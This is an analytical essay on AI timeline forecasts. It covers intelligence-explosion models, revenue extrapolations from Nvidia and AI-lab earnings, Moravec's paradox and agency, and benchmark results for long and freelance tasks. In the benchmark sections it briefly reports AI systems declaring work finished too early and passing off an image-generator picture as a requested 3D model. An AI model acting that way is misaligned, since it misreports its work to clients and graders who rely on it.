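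Eth and Davidson then lower their whole range for r to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more compute each year and the loop would not. They still consider a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely". A calculation in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* suggests that counting experiment compute as a second input could bring r below 1.

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for the whole American economy at only about 0.25. That would still be enough for Erdil's broader economic singularity, which only requires r to exceed 0.1 with the exponents for capital and labour used earlier.

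### The AI Futures Model

Since December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland have based their forecasts partly on a new model, which they adjust using their own judgement. AI Futures Project divides the model into three stages.

The forecasting model's first stage ends with an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The forecasters estimate when this will happen by extending the trend in AI time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a given success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures time horizons on software tasks. The forecasters choose the horizon an automated coder would need, then account for changes in the growth of compute and staff and for AI's help with research. They also allow the horizon's growth to accelerate by itself, because an AI that beats people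 at tasks of every length has no finite horizon.

The middle stage covers "research taste", or skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It ends when AI matches the best human researcher's taste and can do all the research itself. The last stage runs from there to superintelligence, which means AI's lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional at virtually every cognitive task.

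Taste is central because the gains from automated coding gradually run out. Once the laboratory's chips are all busy with experiments, writing code faster helps very little, whereas better judgement gets more from each experiment. The model's version of the r > 1 test is therefore whether improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. The answer depends on how much more the best researchers get from an experiment than the median researcher, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas become harder to find.

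With Lifland's median settings, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, and doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In the takeoff model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, and only 17% of the new simulations speed up at least that quickly. So one of the main groups on the research-first side now has a central case in which progress from better research taste alone would slow down. The simulated takeoffs can still be quick because the new model includes growth in the supply of compute.

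Lifland's adjustments to his model bring him a little closer to the broad-automation view. The model gave a 43% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years, and he raised this to 60%. One of his main reasons was that the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

The new model also puts full coding automation three to five years later than the old one did, mostly because it estimates a smaller research speedup from early AI assistance. The old model didn't properly account for diminishing returns to software research and left out experiment compute, and correcting those problems changed the forecast more than any new evidence did.

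In April 2026 the forecasters brought the date forward again, by about a year and a half. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they adopted METR's revised measurements, added newly tested models, and shortened their estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an automated coder from completing three-year tasks 80% of the time to completing one-year tasks at the same rate, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

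Almost all of these changes affect the stage before coding is automated. The settings for what happens afterwards barely changed, and Kokotajlo had said in December that he didn't expect much evidence about them within a year. Fast progress in coding is a good reason to expect automated coders sooner, but it provides little evidence about whether the loop would accelerate once they exist.

### The questions that divide the two views

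- Can AI do the whole of a researcher's job, including choosing what to study, well before it can do most other remote work?
- Can a laboratory teach it to do so with simulated tasks and its own data, or does it need experience from many industries?
- How much of past software progress came from researchers' ideas, and how much from the growing supply of compute for testing them?
- How much compute does an AI researcher need to match a person, and how many can a laboratory therefore run?
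- How far can software improve on fixed hardware before it reaches its limits?
- Would a system that is superhuman at AI research quickly become good at other jobs? The AI Futures Model assumes a link between the two, but its makers describe that part as very rough. If the link is weak, research could accelerate for some time without much change in the rest of the economy.

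## What revenue trends imply about the date

Erdil's 20-year median comes mainly from the growth of AI revenue. In his April 2025 essay, he estimated how much AI would earn each year if it did all remote work, and then how long revenue would take to reach that amount. He chose revenue because he thought the other trends were worse guides. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do. Extrapolating the share of American income that goes to workers would put full automation a century or more away. Extrapolating how impressive AI seems wouldn't give a date, because nobody knows how impressive it has to become before it can do everyone's job.

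### The $20 trillion threshold

The threshold is the total pay of American workers whose jobs can be done from home. Workers receive about 60% of US output, and the economists Dingel and Neiman estimated in 2020 that these jobs account for 46% of wages. Multiplying the two gives 27.6% of output, or about $7.4 trillion a year on a GDP of $26.8 trillion.

The United States produces around a quarter of world output, so Erdil multiplied the US figure by four and got roughly $30 trillion. Remote jobs make up a smaller share of wages in most other countries, so he then cut this to $20 trillion, choosing the size of the cut by judgement.

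### Three paths to the threshold

Erdil measured progress towards the threshold by the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. As a public company, Nvidia must publish results every quarter. It sells to AI laboratories, large technology companies and other owners of data centres, so its revenue reflects more of the industry than any one developer's does.

NVIDIA (2025) reported revenue of $39.3 billion for the three months to 26 January 2025, its last results before the essay. That is an annual rate of $157 billion, which seven doublings would raise to $20.1 trillion. The date depends on how long each doubling takes, for which Erdil considered three possibilities.

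If revenue doubles every year, it reaches the threshold in seven years. Erdil's own extrapolation gave seven or eight. At Nvidia's growth rates at the time, it would take 8.4 years based on the latest quarter (78% growth) or 6.4 years based on the full financial year (114%). Erdil considered constant growth unrealistic because it assumes no slowdown.

**Linear growth.** Erdil wrote that Nvidia's annualised revenue had risen by about $20 billion every quarter since early 2023. Nvidia reported revenue of $22.1 billion for the quarter ending in January 2024 and $39.3 billion for the same quarter a year later. Its annualised revenue therefore rose by an average of $17 billion a quarter, roughly in line with Erdil's figure. At Erdil's rate, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years, which he called clearly too pessimistic.

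In Erdil's preferred path, the growth rate falls by around 30% with each doubling, so each doubling takes about 1.43 times (1/0.7) as long as the one before.

Here are the years it takes to reach each level if the first doubling takes one year. In the last column, the growth rate halves with each doubling, which is equivalent to linear growth.

| Annual revenue | No slowing | 30% slowing | Growth halves |
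| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $314 billion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $629 billion | 2 | 2.4 | 3 |
| $1.3 trillion | 3 | 4.5 | 7 |
| $2.5 trillion | 4 | 7.4 | 15 |
| $5 trillion | 5 | 11.5 | 31 |
| $10 trillion | 6 | 17.5 | 63 |
| $20 trillion | 7 | 26 | 127 |

The last column gives 127 years instead of 250 because Nvidia's revenue would have needed about two years to double at Erdil's linear rate.

Erdil wrote that the exact figure of 30% affects the date but not the conclusion, since any slowdown at all would lead to multi-decade timelines. This isn't quite right, because the total is only about 10 years if growth slows by 10% with each doubling, and 15 years if it slows by 20%. Reaching 20 years requires a slowdown of about 25% per doubling, and 40% gives 52 years. A multi-decade timeline therefore requires a fairly large slowdown that continues through all seven doublings.

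### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Erdil's main precedent is the dotcom boom. By his figures, the worldwide revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000. Growth then became about ten times slower. Revenue was still below $10 trillion in 2025, and he counted at most two doublings since 2000 after inflation, compared with ten in the decade before. American prices have risen by roughly 85% since 2000, so his count is right only if 2025 revenue was about $6 trillion or less. But even three doublings in 25 years would be a severe slowdown.

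The boom shows that an industry can double every year for a decade and then stop. But it is one example, and its slowdown was sudden, unlike the gradual slowdown on Erdil's path. If Nvidia's revenue doubled every year until it reached $800 billion and every ten years after that, it would take another 46 years to reach $20 trillion.

Manufacturing capacity may also limit revenue growth. On the 80,000 Hours podcast (*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*), Wiblin said the number of machines that print advanced chips was growing by only 20% a year. Nvidia can grow faster than that by designing better chips, charging more or taking factory capacity from other products. In April 2025 Patel guessed that AI chips used about 5% of the most advanced capacity. If that was right, switching all of it to AI would let AI chip production double a little over four times. After that, Nvidia's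 growth would depend much more on higher prices, better designs and new factories.

The reinvestment loop, by contrast, suggests an earlier date. Erdil thinks that once AI has automated much of the economy, the loop will let it escape the bottlenecks that stopped the dotcom boom. But growth on his path keeps slowing up to the threshold. The last two doublings, from $5 trillion to $20 trillion, take more than 14 of the 26 years, when AI would presumably already be doing a large share of remote work. If growth stopped slowing at $5 trillion, so that the last two doublings each took as long as the fifth, the total would be 20 years. That matches Erdil's median, although he doesn't say he reached it this way.

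### Nvidia's revenue since the forecast

Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The table compares Nvidia's quarterly revenue with the three paths, in billions of dollars. The linear path uses Erdil's rate, and the other two start by doubling in one year.

| Quarter ending | Actual | Growth on the year before | Linear | 30% slowing | Constant doubling |
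| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 39.3 | 78% | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| October 2025 | 57.0 | 62% | 54 | 66 | 66 |
| January 2026 | 68.1 | 73% | 59 | 79 | 79 |
| July 2026 | 96.2 | 106% | 69 | 100 | 111 |
| October 2026 | 115.8 | 103% | 74 | 113 | 132 |

The linear path no longer fits Nvidia's revenue. Between July and October 2026, the company's annualised revenue rose by $78 billion, almost as much as the linear path adds in a year.

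The October revenue figure of $115.8 billion is closer to Erdil's slowing path, which gives $113 billion, than to constant doubling. But this match depends on the assumption that the first doubling took a year. It actually took a little over 14 months, and revenue then caught up by growing faster. Over the last year revenue grew by 103%, which is closer to the 100% of constant doubling than to the 71% on Erdil's path.

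Erdil had also cited Nvidia's falling growth rates as a reason to expect a slowdown. Growth had dropped from 265% in January 2024 to 78% a year later, and NVIDIA (2025) reported 62% for October 2025. The decline then reversed, with NVIDIA reporting 73% for January 2026 and 106% for July.

Nvidia's revenue over the next year should show which of the two paths it is following. Its second doubling will be complete when quarterly revenue reaches $157 billion. If revenue keeps growing by 20% a quarter, as it did in the latest quarter, it will reach that level in the quarter ending in April 2027. If the second doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the first, revenue will get there around the end of 2027.

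Nvidia seems to be preparing for the faster path. Tom's Hardware reports that the company has committed $390 billion to suppliers, up from $119 billion two quarters earlier, and expects to fulfil $203 billion of this in the financial year ending in January 2028. Nvidia's costs are about a quarter of its sales, so if all $203 billion went into products sold that year, it would support about $800 billion of revenue, compared with $294 billion in the first three quarters of the current year. Some of the $203 billion may pay for capacity or stock that Nvidia uses later, and the company could be wrong about demand.

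Even if growth starts slowing now, Erdil's method gives a much earlier date than it did in 2025. Nvidia's annualised revenue is $463 billion, 5.4 doublings short of $20 trillion. With no slowing, it would reach that level in early 2032, about the same date as in the original extrapolation. If the next doubling takes a year and each one after it takes 1.43 times as long as the last, revenue reaches $20 trillion around 2040. The same assumptions applied from January 2025 gave 2051. The forecast is now about a decade earlier because growth didn't slow in the 21 months between.

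### What the AI companies earn

Nvidia's sales show what companies spend on chips. AI developers' revenue is a closer measure of what customers pay for AI's work, but the figures are less reliable. Many are "run rates", which multiply a recent month's revenue by 12, and some come from anonymous sources.

The best figures are Anthropic's, because the company had to file them with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives revenue of $16.96 billion for July to September 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the previous quarter. For the whole of 2025 it was only $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. (Quarterly figures in such filings are usually unaudited.)

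OpenAI's revenue figures come only from leaks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report, cites an unnamed person for revenue of $10 billion in the same three months, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Reports of its run-rate conflict. In late September, Mills's Axios article *Scoop* (2026) cited unnamed sources for a figure approaching $70 billion. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts it at about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, with quarterly performance nearly 20% below the company's projections. These figures are also unaudited, and the two companies have historically counted revenue differently, so their combined total is only a rough guide.

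Short trends can also mislead badly, as one did in 2026. In July, Wiblin calculated that Anthropic's revenue had been growing at an annualised 8,400% for five and a half months, and pointed out that under a naive extrapolation it would match world output in early 2028. Anthropic's growth was then slower than linear for one quarter. Its quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, after rising by $6.8 billion between the first and second. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company also returned to an operating loss.

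Wiblin had thought OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for a combined run rate above $200 billion by the end of the year. With OpenAI at about $50 billion, Anthropic would need $150 billion, more than double its annualised third-quarter revenue of $68 billion.

Anthropic's third-quarter growth of 47% is still fast enough to more than quadruple its revenue in a year if sustained. The two companies' combined quarterly revenue rose from roughly $5 billion to $27 billion in a year, doubling about every five months. At that pace, their annualized revenue would reach $20 trillion in about three years. If growth slowed by 30% with each doubling, that would take about 13 years. Erdil's method therefore gives an earlier date with AI developers' revenue than with Nvidia's if growth doesn't slow, and about the same date if it does.

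Patel asked Besiroglu whether he would change his mind if OpenAI earned $100 billion, the amount Patel said would count as AGI under the company's contract. Besiroglu replied that this wouldn't be a big update, since he already thought it perhaps 40% likely, though he didn't say by when. At $500 billion, he would "certainly update quite a lot". Patel objected that if people pay $100 billion for a system, it must be doing something they want. Erdil answered that people also pay trillions of dollars for oil, and nobody infers that oil is about to transform the world economy.

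OpenAI's reported run rate is a tenth of Besiroglu's figure. If its revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach that figure in early 2029, but it would first have to start growing again after two flat months. Nvidia's annualised revenue is already close to $500 billion, but it doesn't meet the test because Besiroglu was talking about what customers pay an AI developer.

### Chip sales are not AI output

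Erdil compared Nvidia's revenue with wages, but companies that buy chips to run AI and sell the results also have to charge enough to cover electricity, buildings, staff and profit. Wiblin put Anthropic's gross margin on running its models at over 70% in May 2026, although people disagree about which costs to include. If AI companies earned $20 trillion at a 70% margin, they would spend $6 trillion on computing, and only part of that would go to Nvidia. Even if Nvidia received all of it, its revenue would need 5.3 doublings from its January 2025 level instead of seven, which would take 13 years instead of 26 on the slowing path.

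Erdil's revenue threshold may also be too high for chip sales. When his essay estimates how much computing power AI workers would need, it calls $10 trillion a year of spending on data-centre compute "generous", which is half of what the threshold requires from Nvidia. Lowering the threshold to $10 trillion shortens the slowing path to 17.5 years.

Chip sales are currently far larger than AI developers' revenue. Nvidia's revenue is running at $463 billion a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at about $108 billion. Some of the difference comes from chips that technology companies use to run AI in their own products, but much of it is a bet on future demand. Wiblin estimated that the largest data-centre companies would invest about $600 billion in AI in 2026, and that they would need about the same amount in revenue every year for a good return, because chips don't last long.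 Anthropic alone has signed purchase and lease commitments of $895 billion, nearly all for computing, or about 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. If investors lost confidence, Nvidia's sales could fall sharply even while people used more AI every month. Extrapolating from those sales would then give a later date for automation.

### Cheap AI would earn less than today's wages

The threshold also assumes that AI will earn as much for a job as people do now. Competition could push that price much lower, and OpenAI is already making what The Straits Times calls aggressive price cuts. If AI did all remote work for a tenth of current wages, it would earn $2 trillion a year. Nvidia's revenue was 3.7 doublings below that level in January 2025 and is now just over two doublings below it. Even with Erdil's slowdown, the original path reaches $2 trillion in a little over six years, around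 2031.

Erdil replies that he expects AI to need a lot of computing power for the jobs it learns last, which would keep its price closer to a human wage, at least at first. Low prices also increase demand. A company that can get a legal contract checked for a few dollars will probably have many more contracts checked, so revenue wouldn't fall as much as the price.

The threshold could also be too low. AI might earn trillions from services that no employee provides today, such as personal tutoring for people who could never have afforded it, and reach $20 trillion while many remote jobs still need people. Total wages for remote work will also grow. And Anthropic's prospectus puts the market at more than $40 trillion in economic value from knowledge workers in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Firm Anthropic Files for IPO Following Sharp Revenue Growth Surge*, though economic value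 may include more than wages, and a company selling shares has an incentive to choose a large number. Doubling the threshold adds only a year if revenue doubles annually, but 12 years on Erdil's slowing path, where the eighth doubling is the longest.

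## Moravec's paradox, agency and long tasks

Erdil expects a slow path to full automation of remote work, partly because of the history of revenue growth and partly because of his view that AI lacks abilities nearly every job requires. He and Barnett discussed two of these, agency and long-context coherence, at length on their podcast. Agency is the ability to pursue a goal through many steps and change the plan when circumstances change. Long-context coherence is the ability to keep track of relevant information and purpose over a long piece of work. Almost everyone has both to some degree, so neither looks impressive in a person. Erdil takes this as a sign that they will be hard to reproduce in a machine.

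### Why old skills are hard to reproduce

Erdil's reasoning starts from Moravec's paradox. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but until the 2010s they couldn't mark every cat in a photograph as well as a person can. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in a 1988 book and explained it by saying that perception and movement evolved long before reasoning. Erdil argued in his December 2024 essay that evolutionary age can't be the whole explanation, because basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do.

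Erdil's own version begins with how little information the genome can hold. The brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take up 100 terabytes at one byte each. He puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes. Its three billion base pairs would take up 750 megabytes at two bits each, but either figure is more than 100,000 times too small for genes to specify the strength of each connection. Genes have room for the brain's general layout, some instincts and its way of learning, which is like the training algorithm in AI. Each person's brain has to learn the rest.

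The leading AI systems already use at least as much computing power as a brain and see far more data. Erdil argues that they would be superhuman if their algorithms were as good as the brain's. So the brain must have better algorithms for some tasks, and he expects these to be old tasks that made a big difference to survival and reproduction. Vision and movement meet both conditions, while research is too recent. Communication is old enough, but being good at it brought little advantage to an animal whose companions were bad at it. Erdil concedes that the argument assumes there was something left to improve, since more time wouldn't have helped if evolution had found the best design early.

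Strong selection also tends to reduce differences between people. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as someone else's for genetic reasons, but Erdil thinks genes could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another. People judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers outdo everyone else, so a skill that everyone shares looks easy. Erdil's rough forecasting rule is that AI should master a task sooner when there is a wider gap between typical and top performers after the same amount of training.

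On the podcast, Erdil used chess to show how wide such a gap can be. Chess programs needed roughly 100,000 times more computing power to get from a club player's level (a rating of about 1200) to a world champion's (2800), but human brains differ very little in size or energy use. Erdil concludes that evolution never optimised people for chess, which left room for huge differences between them. There is no comparable 100,000-fold difference in how well people use a fork. But a champion has usually practised far more than a club player, which weakens the example because Erdil's rule only applies when training time is equal.

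### From movement to agency

The December essay applied the rule to whole occupations. Erdil expected AI to take over novel-writing, composing and parts of senior management relatively early, and surgery, plumbing and car repair late. Neither list included agency, but by March 2025 he was applying the same reasoning to planning, common sense and the ability to carry a plan through. Over five years, models had gone from worse than almost any human programmer to among the best in programming competitions. He saw some improvement in agency, but far less.

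Barnett's main example was Anthropic's model Claude playing Pokémon Red, a video game from the 1990s. Claude had learned from many guides to the game and could have told a stuck player how to get through a cave called Mount Moon. But when Claude played the game, it took about three days to get out of the cave. Barnett had seen a similar problem with Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, which kept returning to the same pages or failed to move on because the right button didn't say "next". In both cases the model seemed to have the relevant knowledge but didn't act on it.

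Models also fail at some short tasks, so length isn't the whole problem. Erdil described two puzzles by Colin Fraser, who writes about the limits of language models. In one, a model has some money and a folder of 16 numbered files, and opening a file costs a dollar. One file contains a password. If any file is empty, so are all the files with lower numbers. The password must therefore be in the last file, since an empty last file would mean that every file was empty. Models that were supposed to be good at reasoning opened files at random until they found the password. In the other puzzle, the password is equally likely to be in any of ten files, and finding it earns three dollars. On average a player would spend more than five dollars looking, so the best move is not to play, but the models usually played.

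Barnett expected AI to solve problems of this kind within a few years. He pointed out that critics kept proposing tests that AI failed, and that AI kept passing them soon afterwards. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, models had improved in about a year from little better than guessing to beating the experts. Erdil replied that once models could solve one set of puzzles, people found others that were no harder for a person but that the models still failed. He didn't see how to extrapolate from this pattern to a date when no such puzzles would be left.

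Patel doubted that agency belongs with the evolutionarily old skills. He said the ability to make and execute a long-term plan sets people apart from animals, which can't book a flight or do remote work. If planning is that recent, evolution has had little time to perfect it, so by Erdil's reasoning AI should master it soon.

Erdil answered that animals do pursue long-term goals, and that the genome is too small for instinct to explain all of this behavior. He suggested that an AI with the abilities animals already have might be enough for AGI. In his view, humans surpassed other animals mainly because language and imitation let them learn from one another, which gave them much better training data than an animal gets from experience.

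This reply works better for some parts of agency than for others. Many animals notice when a route is blocked and try another, so that skill may well be old and highly optimised. The same argument doesn't apply to keeping a six-month project on schedule. Erdil treats small differences between people as a marker of old, optimised skills, but people seem to vary a lot in how well they plan, so the marker doesn't settle whether planning is one of them. He put parts of senior management on the early list because running large organisations is a new skill and some people are vastly better at it than others. The paradox therefore gives a reason to expect AI to have trouble with everyday common sense, but not much reason to expect the same with business strategy.

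### Has anyone tested the paradox?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox altogether. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he pointed out that nobody has ever taken a sample of tasks, rated how hard each one is for people and for AI, and looked for a relationship. Many tasks are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, or too hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts. AI researchers have little reason to discuss these, so they discuss tasks that are easy only for people or only for machines. The paradox is bound to look true when only those tasks are considered.

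Erdil's version avoids some of this criticism. He thinks natural selection obscures the connection between what is difficult for people and what is difficult for AI, not that the two are opposites or unrelated. His rule also covers only tasks that brains can do, so hit songs aren't a counterexample. But he hasn't tested the rule, and he admitted that the essay rested on less evidence than he would have liked.

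The order in which AI has gained abilities doesn't clearly support Erdil. Narayanan noted that researchers used to cite computer vision as a hard problem of the kind Moravec described, until deep learning produced a breakthrough in recognising objects around 2012. Vision evolved long before language, yet AI could recognise objects years before it could hold a fluent conversation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that robots still struggle in unstructured surroundings, as Erdil would expect, but that self-driving vehicles have reached mass deployment, even though driving relies heavily on perception. Erdil can explain exceptions by pointing to data, since he also expects AI to do well where it can train on far more examples than a person sees in a lifetime. But if he can appeal to either the age of an ability or the amount of training data, his rule can fit almost any order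 of events after the fact.

Narayanan suggested that the important difference is between closed and open domains. A chess program can play millions of games under fixed rules and find out immediately who won each one, but a program can't get fast, accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments. He also doubted that abstract reasoning is a separate skill, because reasoning about open-ended problems requires common sense. This view fits Erdil's complaints about AI quite well, but it undermines Erdil's prediction that AI would take over the abstract parts of scientific research early.

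The two explanations have different implications for timelines. If evolution gave people algorithms that AI lacks, someone has to discover equivalents. If the problem is a shortage of feedback, companies may be able to fix it by building better training tasks. Erdil is closer to the second explanation than his argument from evolution suggests. He thought it more than 80% likely that a trillion tokens (word fragments) of data showing models making and carrying out plans could easily be enough to overcome the agency problem. But nobody had such data, and he didn't know how much it would cost to produce. Barnett proposed training models first on recordings of people at work and then through reinforcement learning, and Erdil agreed that this was probably the most promising route.

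### Counting the missing abilities

Besiroglu gave Patel a simple way to estimate how far AI still has to go. AI had gained perhaps three big abilities in about ten years, or about one every three years. These were playing complex games, using language, and abstract reasoning, including maths and coding. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest training runs had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude, or about three for each ability. He then named three abilities that AI might still need for remote work: long-term coherence, agency, and a full understanding of images, sound and other inputs.

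This is fairly encouraging when measured in years. Barnett had made the same kind of argument on the earlier podcast, estimating that three or four missing abilities might put AI only 10 to 15 years away from doing everything. The outlook is worse in terms of compute. Besiroglu thought training compute could grow by perhaps three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres, power supplies and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output, which is enough growth for one more ability. Erdil agreed that AI would probably gain one more by 2030, but he guessed that it wouldn't be agency.

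By a rough calculation, each missing ability delays the date by ten years. Three more abilities would require nine orders of magnitude more training compute. Suppose that compute grows by 3.5 orders of magnitude by 2030 and only doubles each year after that (a rate chosen for illustration). The remaining 5.5 orders of magnitude would take 18 years, until 2048, which is close to Erdil's forecast. With two abilities missing, the date would be 2038, and with four, 2058. But there is no agreed way to count abilities. Besiroglu counted chess, Go and the battle game Dota as one ability, and coherence and agency as two.

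Erdil expects the list to grow. He argued that as AI improves, people notice abilities they had overlooked because AI was too bad at other things for them to matter. Questions about what happens when someone moves one object on top of another once seemed to show what AI was missing, but models became good at answering them and the economy didn't transform. Someone in 2010 could also have said that only one or two problems remained. Barnett replied that the abilities might be worth much more together than separately, in which case AI's economic impact could arrive rather suddenly once the last one was in place.

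Patel objected that the missing pieces, including agency, might take little extra compute. Turning a language model into a chatbot had taken about 1% more compute, and teaching models to reason also seemed to need only a small fraction of the total. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looks easy only in hindsight. A developer in 2015 would first have needed tens of thousands of chips, tens of trillions of tokens of text and much faster models. He thought agency might look just as simple after years of work on everything it depends on.

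Events since then favour Patel somewhat. According to Wiblin, most people found AI agents too unreliable to use until late 2025, then in December tens of thousands of programmers found that they could hand them large projects. As far as he could tell, this happened without any progress on supposed obstacles such as learning continuously on the job. The best explanation he had heard was that more data, compute and reinforcement learning had made mistakes rare enough for models to complete long chains of steps. If that's right, at least some agency came from making existing abilities more reliable rather than from adding a new one.

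Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, proposed another method that doesn't require a list. He argued that current trends are a poor guide to abilities that AI doesn't have yet, and that forecasters should start from the brain instead. Developers can already match the brain's computing power and, for most tasks, its supply of data, but they lack its learning algorithm. Erdil assumed that finding one as good would take somewhere between the compute that AI developers had used so far, which he put at up to 1e30 FLOP, and 1e45 FLOP, a physical upper limit on the useful computation in all of evolution. He treated each order of magnitude in that range as equally likely. If the total compute used rises a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the 15 orders, which gives a 20% chance of finding such an algorithm by then.

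Erdil halved this to 10% in case the method was wrong, then said the true figure should be significantly higher because extra compute can make up for a worse algorithm. The calculation explains how he can think human-level AI by 2030 is quite possible and still expect it much later. But the equal odds for each order of magnitude reflect ignorance of how hard the problem is rather than evidence about it.

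### How long a task AI can complete

Patel also cited METR's time horizons. In April 2025 they were doubling about every seven months, a pace at which AIs would be able to do month-long or even year-long tasks by 2030. Erdil objected that METR had to choose compact, self-contained tasks with clear measures of success. He said a person who did well on them would probably be a good researcher, but an AI that did well might lack many of that person's other abilities.

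The horizons have since grown faster than the trend Patel described. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a METR staff member explained that a January forecast was outdated by February. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about five hours, and the forecast was that this horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that were long enough. Of the 19 that would take a person over eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Wiblin reported that by July the best models had reached the top of METR's scale.

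A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, so METR also reports horizons at 80%, which are shorter. If the risk of a fatal mistake were the same in every hour of work, a system with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of just under four hours at 80% and about ten minutes at 99%. In practice, failures cluster in particular tasks. Wiblin described METR's rule of thumb that AI always succeeds at about a third of tasks at the 50% horizon, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest. Retrying helps only with the tasks it sometimes completes.

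The human times may also make AI look more capable than it is, because METR times people who have never seen the code before. Wiblin thought someone who worked with the code every day might need as little as a tenth of the time in some cases.

How long a task AI can complete depends heavily on whether it can check its own work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon was around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. For typical tasks inside AI companies, it was a third to half as long as on METR's. If the horizon on METR's tasks is 12 hours, these ratios give about six working weeks for the easily checked tasks and four to six hours for the typical ones.

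A model can write a set of tests and keep changing its program until the program passes them, so a bad early decision rarely ruins the result. Redwood Research tried this on two projects that would take people 3 to 30 years. After one or two hours of written guidance, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor and the system tended to declare the work finished too early.

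Very long tasks may not require much long-context coherence if AI can divide them up. A test with a hundred short sums takes a child a long time, but it is a series of short tasks, and the METR staff member suspected that many months-long software projects are similar. Some AI systems could act as managers and assign pieces of a few days each to others. The staff member doubted that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But if it works even fairly well, coherence may not belong on Besiroglu's list as a separate ability.

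### Freelance projects

Six months after Erdil complained that no benchmark measured remote work, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released one that comes close to doing so. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes it as 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. A typical project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and is worth $200, according to Scale AI. Human judges compare the AI's work with the paid freelancer's, and a project counts as automated if the AI's version is at least as good.

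| Best result | Projects automated | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At launch, October 2025 | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 38 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 99 | 41.3% |

The November result comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report on the official ranking. The two runners-up, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21%, so a single model accounts for much of the latest jump.

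The best score has doubled about every three months, but it can't double twice more without exceeding 100%. It is more sensible to extrapolate the odds of success (successes divided by failures), which have risen about 27-fold since launch, from 6 successes and 234 failures to 99 successes and 141 failures. At that pace, the score would reach 95% in another year or so, around the end of 2027.

Some of the increase came from how the testers run the models. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which announced the July results, describes a set-up with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a separate AI critic that sends weak work back. These aids are reasonable, and a customer could use them too, but they mean the scores don't measure improvement in the models alone.

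The July analysis also found that AI was no less likely to succeed at projects that took people longer. This is evidence against the idea that length is the main obstacle, and against the expectation that AI will master remote work by gradually handling longer tasks. Models finished some work, such as digital art, in minutes when a person would need hours, but they couldn't transcribe music. Welingelichte Kringen reported that projects with many files that must be consistent with one another, such as a 3D model of a house, remained among the hardest.

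AI does much better on another benchmark, OpenAI's GDPval, which covers well-specified tasks from 44 professions. When GDPval came out in September 2025, the best models beat human experts about 40% of the time. By mid-2026, Wiblin reported, graders preferred the human's answer to Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. That summer, Fable 5 was still failing 84% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

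Part of the difference may come from the grading, because AIs rather than people graded the later GDPval results. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on its own projects, the judge passed 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's work, while human judges passed 8.3%. One of OpenAI's models delivered a convincing picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator instead of the 3D model the client had asked for. A judge could notice this only by opening the 3D file.

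Even a perfect score on either benchmark wouldn't amount to full automation of remote work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expected progress on both to correlate with real usefulness, but considered the tasks too well defined and self-contained to represent whole professions. The freelance projects don't involve talking to the client or working for months. A newer test, AA-Briefcase, simulates a month of work in fields such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files and colleagues who want different things. Wiblin reported that Fable 5 met all of a task's requirements only about 3% of the time.

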